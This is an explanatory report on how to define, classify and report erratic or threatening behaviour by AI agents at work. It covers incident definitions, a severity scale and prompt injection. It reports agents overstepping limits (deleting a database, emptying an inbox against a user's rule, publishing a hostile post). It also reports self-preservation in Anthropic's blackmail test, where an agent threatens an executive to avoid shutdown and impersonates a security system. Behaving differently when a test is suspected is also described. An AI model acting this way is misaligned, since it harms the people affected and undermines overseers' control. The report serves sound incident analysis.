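# How to define, detect and report erratic or threatening behaviour by AI agents at work

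## AI agents in business and why reports about them are hard to judge

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, over several steps, toward a goal someone has set. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a mailbox search, a customer database look-up or a bank transfer. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of a letter, which a language model alone can draft but an agent can also email.

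Some automated messages come from workflows rather than agents. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, distinguishes the two in its guide *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, the model fills in parts of a path that a programmer laid down in advance, while in an agent the model chooses the next step. A reminder about an unpaid invoice may come from either, and the person who opens it can't tell which. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a workflow's code at least shows which steps the program could have taken.

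Companies now connect agents to customer records, ticketing systems, databases and financial software, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes. Some agents have acted erratically, and people have accused a few of making threats. Anyone judging such an accusation needs to know how an agent comes to send a message and who kept a record of it.

### How widely businesses use agents

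National statistics offices mostly ask businesses about AI in general rather than about agents. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. About 18% used large language models, which agents run on. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 18% of US firms used AI in April 2026 and expected about 22% to do so by the autumn. Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 6.1% two years earlier.

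These figures are hard to compare. The British survey leaves out the smallest firms, the American one covers the past two weeks, and the Canadian one covers the past twelve months. Surveys of senior executives give far higher figures. One that the ONS cites gives 71% for UK firms.

There is little official data on AI agents specifically. *AI Adoption Research*, a survey of 3,500 businesses for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 16% of UK businesses used AI and 7% of those businesses used "agentic AI", which is roughly one in a hundred of all businesses. DSIT published the result in February 2026, but the interviews took place between February and May 2025, so it is a poor guide to current use.

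Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the tools that agents use. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, and programmers publish connectors for it on public platforms. Stein counted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 and used downloads to estimate how much each was used. Over those sixteen months, the share of downloads that went to tools which change something, such as by sending an email, editing a file or clicking in a browser, rose from 27% to 65%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, gives the starting share as 24%. It also reports that the number of connectors that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Stein acknowledges that downloads don't show whether a tool was ever used.

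Software and IT account for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, while 14% of the tools serve finance and business management. Office work is more prominent in the American figures, which cover all types of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

### How an agent works

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to handle its accounts mailbox. The business has told the agent to answer routine questions, chase overdue invoices and pass disputes to a named colleague. These standing instructions, which the agent receives before any user speaks to it, are called the system prompt. The agent has four tools, which search the mail, open a message, look up an invoice and send a reply. On Monday morning, a clerk tells it to clear the weekend's mail.

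From there the work runs in a loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* sets out for the company's own agent software:

1. An ordinary program sends the model the system prompt, the list of tools and the clerk's instruction.
2. The model outputs text. Part of that text can be a request, in a fixed format, to call a tool, in this case a search for unread mail.
3. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text so far.
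4. The program sends the model everything again, and the model outputs its next request: open the message from a café owner who bought forty chairs, then look up her invoice, then send her a reminder.
5. When the model produces an answer that contains no tool request, such as a note that it has dealt with eleven messages and passed on one, the loop ends.

The wholesaler decides how much the agent does unsupervised. It can let some tools run without asking, block others, and hold the rest until a person approves. A cautious business would let the agent read freely but have the clerk approve each outgoing email, while a busy one might approve everything beforehand. In Anthropic's software, the number of steps has no limit unless someone sets one. When a person or a rule refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it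 could not proceed. An odd action in the middle of a run is therefore sometimes just a response to a tool being blocked one step earlier.

GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that at each step the model receives the system prompt, the user's message and every earlier tool call with its result. A mistake therefore stays in the text, and later steps build on it. If the look-up returns another customer's invoice, the reminder will demand the wrong sum, and when the café owner objects, the agent may treat her as a late payer making excuses. Anthropic's guide warns of such "compounding errors". Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that repair computer systems, also told TechTarget that an agent can make things worse by acting on a wrong decision it has made.

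This history, saved with timestamps, is the agent log. It records what people told the agent, what the agent wrote and which tools it called. Anthropic's software outputs the material for a log during the run, with one message for each model output and each tool result, but someone still has to store these messages. Even a full log may lack the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, because a setting controls whether the business receives that text.

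The loop is also vulnerable because incoming mail reaches the model in the same stream of text as the wholesaler's instructions, and the model may fail to keep them apart. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text or page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A mailbox is an easy target because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent can carry out such an instruction only if it has a suitable tool. The accounts agent has one, since it can send email in the company's name.

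### Why two identical runs can differ

Suppose the café owner complains about a nasty reminder. If the wholesaler runs the agent again on the same mail and it writes a courteous reminder, that is very little evidence against the complaint.

A language model scores every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the software then draws one at random, favouring high scores. The chance of drawing a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2, the lower-scoring one comes up about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, the default with most providers. At 0.5 it comes up less than 2% of the time, and at 0 the software always picks the higher-scoring one. A different word early in a run changes the text that every later step builds on.

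Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. Runs can still differ because the provider's servers process requests in batches, spread them over many machines and round numbers off, according to *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026). The remaining differences can be small. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of one test at temperature 0 differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540.

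The experiment closest to office work is in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), which gave six models 19 tasks with email, calendars, contacts and the like, and ran each task ten times at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan then compared the runs in pairs. To compare the order of the tools, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divided that by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. This score averaged 0.87, so the agents mostly took the same steps. On average, two runs shared 69% of the details that went into each tool call, such as search terms, dates and the body of an email. That share dropped to 52% for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". The closing answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases.

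Yagubyan regards the variation in details as harmless, because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. But the scoring checked that the right tools ran, that key details such as the recipient and the date were correct, and that the answer covered the request, so a polite reminder and a menacing one to the same address could both have passed. Most of the models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulated tools returned the same results every time, unlike a real mailbox.

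Newer tests suggest that results, as opposed to wording, are fairly stable across repeated runs. *ContractBench* (2026) covered 25 models, and 86.6% of model-task pairs had the same result on all three runs. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested infotainment systems, and 25 of 30 runs matched the usual outcome for their scenario. The differences came mainly from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict.

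A small number of reruns can easily miss rare conduct. If an agent sends a menacing email once in a hundred runs, ten reruns will miss it about nine times out of ten. The wholesaler would need around 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Who is involved and who holds the records

A rerun settles little, so the records of the original run matter a great deal, and several parties hold them. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the business or person that sets up and runs the agent, here the wholesaler (some documents call it the "operator"). The clerk is the user. The café owner is an outsider who receives the agent's messages without having set it up or asked it for anything, and she may not know it exists.

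| Party | Records it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | If it hosts the model, the text that reached the model at each step, for as long as it keeps such data | What happened in the deployer's own systems, and who approved it |
| Deployer | System prompt, tools and permissions, sent mail, and the agent log if someone saved it | How the developer trained the model or last changed it |
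| User | The instruction and the agent's closing answer | Most of the steps in between, and often the system prompt |
| Outsider | The message and her own earlier mail | Everything else |

Real arrangements are often more complicated. A 2026 Indian Express article on agents that "go rogue" also lists an integrator among those who share responsibility. The integrator might be a software firm that sold the wholesaler a ready-made mailbox agent. The firm may have written part of the system prompt, and the wholesaler may never have read that part. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so those developers have little chance of observing an incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for this reason that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, and point out that no standards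 exist for such reports.

Individuals can deploy agents too. Matias and Zhang mention Muse, an agent system that Meta released in September 2026 and that quickly reached over four million users. The ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education while only 35% of businesses reported using it, which suggests that some staff use tools their employer hasn't counted. If one of those tools is an agent, its log may be in an employee's private account.

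Suppose the café owner's reminder closed with a warning that, unless she paid by Friday, her landlord would hear about it. That would be a threat if a person wrote it, but in an agent's message the same words could have several origins. The wholesaler's system prompt may have included an instruction to spell out consequences in final notices. Someone else's email may have contained an injected instruction. The clerk may have written the line and let it go out under the agent's name. The customer database may have listed the landlord as the second billing contact, so that the "threat" was a clumsy way of saying who would get the next copy of the invoice. Or the agent may have produced the warning without anyone asking for it. The café owner can't tell which of these happened, because the wholesaler, the software firm or the developer holds the instructions, inputs and settings that would explain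 the message.

Readers cannot simply rely on what companies say about their AI systems. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe their systems as surprising and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, but as mere tools in careless hands when it is mundane. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher whom the newspaper cites, argues that words like "scheming" and "rogue" bring in assumptions about intention that the behaviour itself may not establish. A story that an investor told in January 2026 about a blackmailing AI agent presents the same difficulty.

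## What counts as erratic or threatening behaviour

Blackmail is a fairly precise accusation against a person, but against an AI agent it can be as loose as "rogue" or "out of control", which people might say of a wrong invoice, a deleted folder or a frightening email. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against using "AI gone rogue" for cases as different as a person directing an agent to do harm, an agent exceeding its task without anyone's direction, and a model giving a wrong answer. The wholesaler needs to know what kind of event led to a nasty reminder before it can decide how to respond, which might mean disciplining a clerk, restricting the agent or correcting an invoice.

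### From plain error to coercion

A plain error is a failure at the agent's actual task, such as when the wholesaler's agent looks up the wrong invoice and asks the café owner for £1,900 instead of £190. The wholesaler should correct the sum and find out why the look-up failed, but the error doesn't need a special category.

An agent's behaviour is erratic when it departs from its task or usual conduct in a way the deployer did not ask for and could not have expected. An accounts agent that closes the café owner's account, or writes to her forty times in one night, has behaved erratically. Odd wording alone doesn't qualify. Yagubyan's repeated runs showed that details vary from one run to the next, so it is normal for a reminder to read differently from last week's.

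"Could not have expected" is the harder part of that definition to apply. A deployer who wants to avoid blame will claim that nobody could have foreseen the event, and one who wants to play it down will claim that agents sometimes do this. A better test is what a careful deployer would have expected from the system prompt, the tools and the earlier logs.

A threat is a message that tells a person or organisation they will be harmed, either whatever they do or unless they do what the sender wants. If an agent writes to a café owner, "Pay by Friday or your landlord will hear about it", that is a threat. So is "Your landlord will hear about this tomorrow", even though it gives her no way to prevent the harm. She is harmed if she ends up worse off than if the sender had left her alone. A 2% discount for prompt payment is therefore an offer, even though she loses the discount by paying late. Rudeness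 isn't a threat either. An email that calls her a liar doesn't warn her of harm, though it may be a good reason to switch the agent off.

Many ordinary business letters are threats under this definition. A final notice that the wholesaler will charge interest after 30 days has the same form as the message about the landlord. Readers can't tell from the wording alone whether the pressure is legitimate. That depends on whether the wholesaler approved the message and is entitled to do what it announces, and the café owner may be unable to check either. "Threat" is therefore used here for any message of this form, whether or not it is legitimate.

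Coercion is pressure on someone to change a decision, by a threat or by harm already done. Harm already done is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent cancels the café owner's next delivery without warning, then writes to ask whether she would like to reconsider her complaint. A search of its emails for threatening words would find nothing. Pressure without harm or a threat of harm is not coercion. Eurasia Review describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The deception was alarming, but on this account the agent neither harmed the maintainer nor threatened to.

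People can also do harm through an agent. If the clerk tells the accounts agent to bring up the landlord, the café owner receives the same threat. The agent should have refused the instruction, but following it wasn't erratic. A threat is a kind of message and erratic behaviour is a departure from a task, so an event can be either, both or neither.

### Why intentions stay out of the definition

These definitions don't mention what the agent wanted. Even coercion, which sounds like a matter of purpose, can be defined by visible messages or actions from the agent that make a harm depend on a decision.

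One practical reason is that the café owner has only the email to go on. If a threat required an intention to frighten her, she could never report one, and the wholesaler could dismiss any complaint by arguing that software has no intentions. Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have anything like intentions, and an accounts department shouldn't have to settle that question before apologising to a customer.

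The deployer may have the log, which may contain text that looks like a motive. If the model wrote "she needs a push" before it drafted the reminder, an investigator should keep that line, but it is still output from the model whose conduct is in question. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something only produces more output. Eurasia Review argues that an agent's fluent explanation of its conduct can't replace tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected. It recommends that records keep observed behaviour separate from researchers' guesses about what the agent intended.

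A serious argument for including intent in the definition is that an agent that deletes files by mistake poses a different risk from one that deletes them and covers it up. A definition that ignored this difference would be a poor guide to what might happen next. But most of what people mean by covering up can be reported as observation. Instead of "the agent tried to hide the deletion", the reporter can write "the agent deleted forty files at 10:02 and told the clerk at 10:05 that it had changed nothing". The second version is more damning and easier to check, and it is true whether or not machines have minds.

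### What the published definitions cover

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition of misconduct by AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

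An "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers measures the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The event can occur in development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

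The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. The agencies' examples also go beyond computer security, to unauthorised payments, contact with outsiders and movements of machinery.

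The email to the café owner doesn't fit this definition well. The agent had permission to write to her, and doing so was part of its job. The definition includes implicit policies, and one could argue that every decent business has one against bringing a customer's landlord into a dispute. But the policies must fix the scope of the task or secure human oversight, and a rule about what a reminder may contain isn't obviously either kind. One could also object that a single email isn't "significant". The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so the threshold for significance is unsettled.

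The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The four are: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard.

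This definition applies whether or not the agent stayed within its permissions, which helps the café owner. But how it classifies the email depends on her reaction. If she ignores the email and the landlord never hears about it, her case is at most a hazard. If she panics and pays £1,900 that she doesn't owe, it becomes an incident, because she has lost money. If she loses sleep for a week, the classification depends on whether that counts as harm to health. That may be acceptable for statistics on harm, but the wholesaler has to decide what to do on the day the email goes out.

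Some collections have looser criteria. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The database would therefore be more likely to accept the café owner's complaint, but also more likely to accept rumours.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stay within the bounds of their task, a middle tier is for those that subvert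 routine security or monitoring, and the highest is for those that resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A Claude model then ranks the cases within each tier. For overreach, it estimates how difficult a person would have found it to do what the agent did. For deception, it estimates how difficult it would have been to uncover the deception reliably.

Tying the tiers to oversight is a good idea, because deployers can then see which safeguard would have been enough. But the words "knowingly" and "deliberately" require proof of intent that a log can't provide. The scales also measure danger to human control rather than danger to people. An agent that threatens a customer from its normal mailbox and leaves the email in the sent folder would score low on both scales, because it used a tool it was supposed to use and hid nothing. Routine monitoring would probably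 find the email, but only after the customer had read it.

So all three schemes can miss a threat that an agent makes within its permissions. This is probably the most likely kind of threat in an office, since an agent needs only a mailbox to make one.

### The dispute over "uninstructed"

Under the American definition, whether an event is a control incident depends on whether the agent was instructed to act as it did. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. They treat a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave on cue, the same way. If the accounts agent threatened late payers because a stranger's email told it to, the threat would not be a control incident. Frances M. Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, sums up the test as whether the agent itself departed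 from its mandate.

The rule is sensible. After an injection, the wholesaler needs to find the malicious email, block its sender and check which other agents read it. After an uninstructed threat, there is no sender to block, and every agent with the same model and system prompt could do the same. A developer that wants to know how often its model misbehaves unprompted would also learn little from a count that included every attack. NIST may adopt the distinction in its main guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

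Critics say this distinction is hard to apply. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an expert at the identity security company BeyondTrust argues that the agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident occurs. The investigator has only an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. The Lebanon24 piece is an Arabic summary of an article that BeyondTrust sponsored on the news site BleepingComputer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of injected actions a blind spot. The co-founder also objects that the document is addressed to organisations that train or test agents, although the outsiders affected by recent incidents were doing neither. The difficulty these critics describe is real, but both sell products in this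 area, so their remedies call for some caution.

In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says that an attacker working through an agent might not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails. TechInformed reports on official guidance that describes a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few permissions manipulates into doing what they could not do themselves. Because the action runs under the agent's identity, the audit log may look legitimate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that traditional monitoring may not capture prompt injections.

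How much this matters depends on who is asking. A full agent log includes the text the model received, so it should contain any injected instruction, and a deployer with such a log can often settle the question within hours or days. A deployer with only a list of sent emails can't, and neither can the café owner, however long she waits. The objection is mostly about timing and access, and doesn't invalidate the distinction.

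The natural reply is to classify the behaviour first and the cause later, as two separate entries in the record. The behaviour entry depends only on what people can observe, so the wholesaler can record at once that the agent sent a threat to a customer. The cause entry would start as "unknown" and change when evidence arrives. Existing schemes work a little like this. Sidhu and colleagues describe one taxonomy of failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential", to show how firmly the evidence supports it. They also find no harm in using several taxonomies at once, because why an incident happened and what harm it did are separate questions.

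This reply answers most of the objection. In the first hour the wholesaler would do much the same whatever the cause: stop the agent, save the log and write to the café owner. It can both block suspicious senders and pause similar agents, with a little inconvenience. But the reply doesn't help when something depends on the cause from the start. Green expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If a contract obliges a supplier to pay for control incidents, the supplier has a motive to blame an injection or leave the cause as "unknown". A sensible rule is that nobody may record an injection as the known cause until they can point to the injected text. Any published count of control incidents should also give the number of unresolved cases, since some of them will be control incidents.

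An incident can include both instructed and uninstructed actions, so an investigator has to trace the cause of each one separately. For example, an injected email might tell an agent to send customers new bank details, and the agent might threaten to call a café owner's landlord when she queries the change. The attacker asked for the new bank details to be sent, but nobody asked for the threat. Vague instructions from the deployer can also make it hard to tell whether an action was instructed. "Be firm with late payers" doesn't direct anyone to involve a landlord, but "Spell out every consequence you can think of" comes much closer. It helps to ask whether a reasonable new employee, given the same instruction, would have thought the action was part of the job.

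### A decision procedure

Five questions are enough to classify most events. The question about instructions comes last because its answer usually arrives last.

1. Was the action in scope? Compare it with the system prompt, the user's instruction and the agent's ordinary work. Permission to use a tool doesn't settle the matter. As Eurasia Review notes, a purchasing agent may have permission to compare offers without having permission to place an order.
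2. Did the agent announce harm, make harm conditional on someone's choice, or do harm and tie it to a decision? Copy out the exact words or list the exact actions.
3. Who received it? The possible answers are nobody (a draft that someone stopped), a person at the deployer, an outsider, or the public.
4. Could the agent, or whoever instructed it, carry out the harm? Look at its tools, its permissions and the information it held. A bluff is still a threat, but it is usually a less serious one.
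5. Did anyone instruct it? Answer "the deployer or a user", "an attacker", "nobody" or "unknown", and give the evidence.

If the agent announced harm or made it conditional, the event is a threat. If it also pressed for a decision, the event is coercion. If it did harm first and then tied the harm to a decision, the event is coercion without a prior threat. An event with none of these features is an error if the agent was doing its task badly, and erratic behaviour if it left the task in a way that no careful deployer would have expected. A threat can also be erratic, and usually is if nobody instructed the agent to make it. If nobody instructed the agent to act as it did, the deployer should also check whether the event meets the American definition of a control incident.

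The café owner can answer only the questions about the harm and the recipient. Her answers are enough to establish that she received a threat, and she shouldn't have to prove anything about prompts or permissions before the wholesaler takes her seriously.

### How serious it is

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up their own severity scores before anything goes wrong. A small business can manage with four levels:

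| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1, contained | The effect stayed inside the deployer's systems or a test, and someone stopped or reversed it at little cost |
| 2, limited | An outsider received hostile messages or a threat that neither the agent nor anyone behind it could carry out, or the event caused a modest loss |
| 3, serious | A threat that the agent or someone behind it could carry out reached a real person, or the event did substantial harm to someone's money, data, work or reputation |
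| 4, critical | Someone gave in to a threat and suffered serious loss, the threatened harm took place and was serious, or the event put a life in danger |

An event moves up one level, to a maximum of 4, if the agent carried on after someone told it to stop, or if it gave the user an account that the log contradicts. This rule covers much of what METR's scales measure without requiring anyone to decide what the agent knew. A routine notice needs no level if the deployer approved it and is entitled to impose its consequences.

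Near-misses and tests should get both an actual level, for what happened, and a potential level, for what would foreseeably have happened without the safeguard or outside the test. If the clerk catches the landlord email in the approval queue, the actual level is 1. The potential level is 3 if the agent had the landlord's address, since it could have written to him, and 2 if it didn't have the address.

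The scale doesn't specify how to count incidents. If the agent sends the same threat to forty customers, that could be one incident or forty, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Recording one incident with forty recipients keeps both numbers, which matters when comparing businesses later.

### Five cases

The evidence for the five cases below varies widely in quality. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software company. Another agent, running on the OpenClaw software, emptied much of the inbox of a Meta director who had given it a safety rule. Another published a hostile blog post about a volunteer at matplotlib, a free plotting library, after he rejected its code. The other two cases come from tests. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine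 business, an agent threatened a supplier with legal action. In the other test, an agent sent an email threatening to expose a fictional executive's affair unless he called off its replacement.

| Case | In scope? | Harm announced or conditional? | Who received it? | Could the agent carry it out? | Instructed? | Class and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | No, the task was routine | No | Nobody, but the company lost its data | Already done | No sign of it | Erratic; 3 |
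| Emptied inbox | No, it broke the user's rule | No | The user | Already done | No, she tried to stop it | Erratic; 2, raised to 3 |
| Hostile blog post | Doubtful for a coding agent | No, the harm came first | The public | Already done | Unknown from the post alone | Coercion without prior threat, if it pressed him to reconsider; 3 |
| Legal threat to a supplier | The email was, the threat is doubtful | Yes | A simulated supplier | No, it had no means to sue | Not to make a threat | Threat and coercion; 1, potentially 2 |
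| Blackmail email | The email was, the blackmail was not | Yes | A fictional executive | Yes, within the test | Not to blackmail anyone | Threat and coercion; 1, potentially 3 |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The blog post would drop to level 2 if hardly anyone read it, and it would be erratic behaviour rather than coercion if the agent was only complaining about a decision it treated as final. The database case shows why scope and permission need separate answers. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, so the deletion was within its permissions but far outside its task.

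The published definitions fit the database and inbox cases best. Both look like control incidents under the American definition if they count as significant, and both involved a loss of data that could count as harm to property. The OECD's incident monitor labels the inbox case an incident in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, though an AI system wrote the explanation and the OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views. The explanation cites harm to property and "disruption of normal operations". The OECD's definition mentions disruption only for critical infrastructure, which an inbox is not, so only the lost emails can justify the label.

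The blog post is harder to classify because damage to someone's reputation isn't one of the OECD's four harms and would have to qualify as a violation of rights. The supplier and the executive did not exist, so neither threat caused harm that the OECD would count. METR excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which rules out the blackmail email. The American definition covers testing, but a threat sent through a permitted mailbox would count only if sending it were treated as a breach of the limits on the agent's task.

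## Threats and coercion in controlled tests

The blackmail email to a fictional executive comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. The two worst models blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, but this is a result from a controlled test, not a forecast of what agents will do in offices.

### The blackmail experiment

The researchers simulated a company and gave an AI agent access to the company's email and the freedom to act on its own. In one run described by the news site VentureBeat, an agent built on a Claude model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. It also learned that the company would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. It wrote to Johnson that the board and others would receive details of the affair if he went ahead with the shutdown. "Cancel the 5pm wipe," it added,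 "and this information remains confidential."

Anthropic had already described a version of this test in the system card, or technical report, released with its Claude 4 models. The target in that version was the engineer in charge of replacing the model, according to a passage Simon Willison quotes in his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*. The 2025 study extended the test to 16 models from several developers. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic ran each model 100 times, as Rivasseau (2026) notes in *I must delete the evidence*, so the difference between 80% and 79% is one run.

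The researchers then varied the pressure on the agent. Either a threat to replace it or a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's new direction led to harmful behaviour. Some models used blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. In control runs with neither the threat nor the conflict, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

Direct instructions reduced blackmail but did not stop it. When the researchers told the agent, among other things, not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

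A count of blackmail emails also leaves out some of the harm. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat to Johnson but emailed his wife about the affair. It posed as an automated security system and falsely claimed that company policy required the notice.

In another variation, the researchers had Claude assess whether the scenario was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Suspecting a test may have made Claude behave better, but the researchers didn't assign the two conclusions at random, so whatever led Claude to one of them may also have affected what it did next. Asking the question also seems to have affected its behaviour. If the model was Opus 4, which had a blackmail rate of 96% without the question, its overall rate must have fallen, because both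 rates with the question are below 96%.

### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that the agent had few ways out. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic itself emphasised that it had limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways. The researchers replied that models from different developers had behaved alike, which suggested a risk common to agents built on large language models. This similarity makes a quirk of one company's training an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models would behave the same way in a less restrictive scenario, because they all faced the same restrictions.

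The researchers also planted the secret. Few real mailboxes contain both proof of an affair and news that the agent is about to be shut down. But many contain something a person would rather keep private, and even an accounts mailbox shows who can't pay their bills. The researchers advised companies to let agents read only what they need and to require human approval for irreversible actions.

Benjamin Wright, one of the study's authors, told VentureBeat that the tests left out safeguards such as human review of the agent's output. Lynch said permission barriers largely prevented the AI systems of the time from doing what the agents did in the tests. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. Their experiment therefore makes a story like the investor's conceivable, but it isn't evidence that it is true.

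The third objection is that models may recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. This objection has become more important since 2025, because such adjustments could make a low blackmail rate as misleading as a high one.

### Why newer Claude models stopped

Anthropic's article *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. In a longer technical account with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier behaviour to a gap in training. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, then on examples of how to behave. For Claude 4, nearly all the examples of harmless behaviour were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The blackmail test gave the model tools and a dilemma, which those examples didn't cover, so it relied on patterns from the initial training text. That text included plenty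 of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people, and the model in effect continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story.

Some evidence supports this account. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misconduct, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether later stages of training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, but rejected this because the models' behaviour improved during those stages. Their explanation partly supports the complaint that the scenario was contrived, since its drama helped cause the behaviour. But it isn't very reassuring, because the agent still sends the blackmail email even if it does so to continue a story.

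The researchers tried several remedies on Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. About 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for that conduct, the rate fell to about 3%, and more examples of this kind brought it to about 1%. Chats in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well with 1/28 as much text. In a separate experiment, a large set of stories and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

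Training a model on near-copies of a test can hide a problem instead of solving it. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that Anthropic trained on near-copies, so this training doesn't explain the perfect scores of later models. However, those models' training data may have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models whose initial training came before the 2025 study was published.

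*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that recognising a test can lower the blackmail rate. When an experiment suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This is still far below 96%, so training probably accounts for most of the difference, but the original 0% understated the model's tendency to blackmail.

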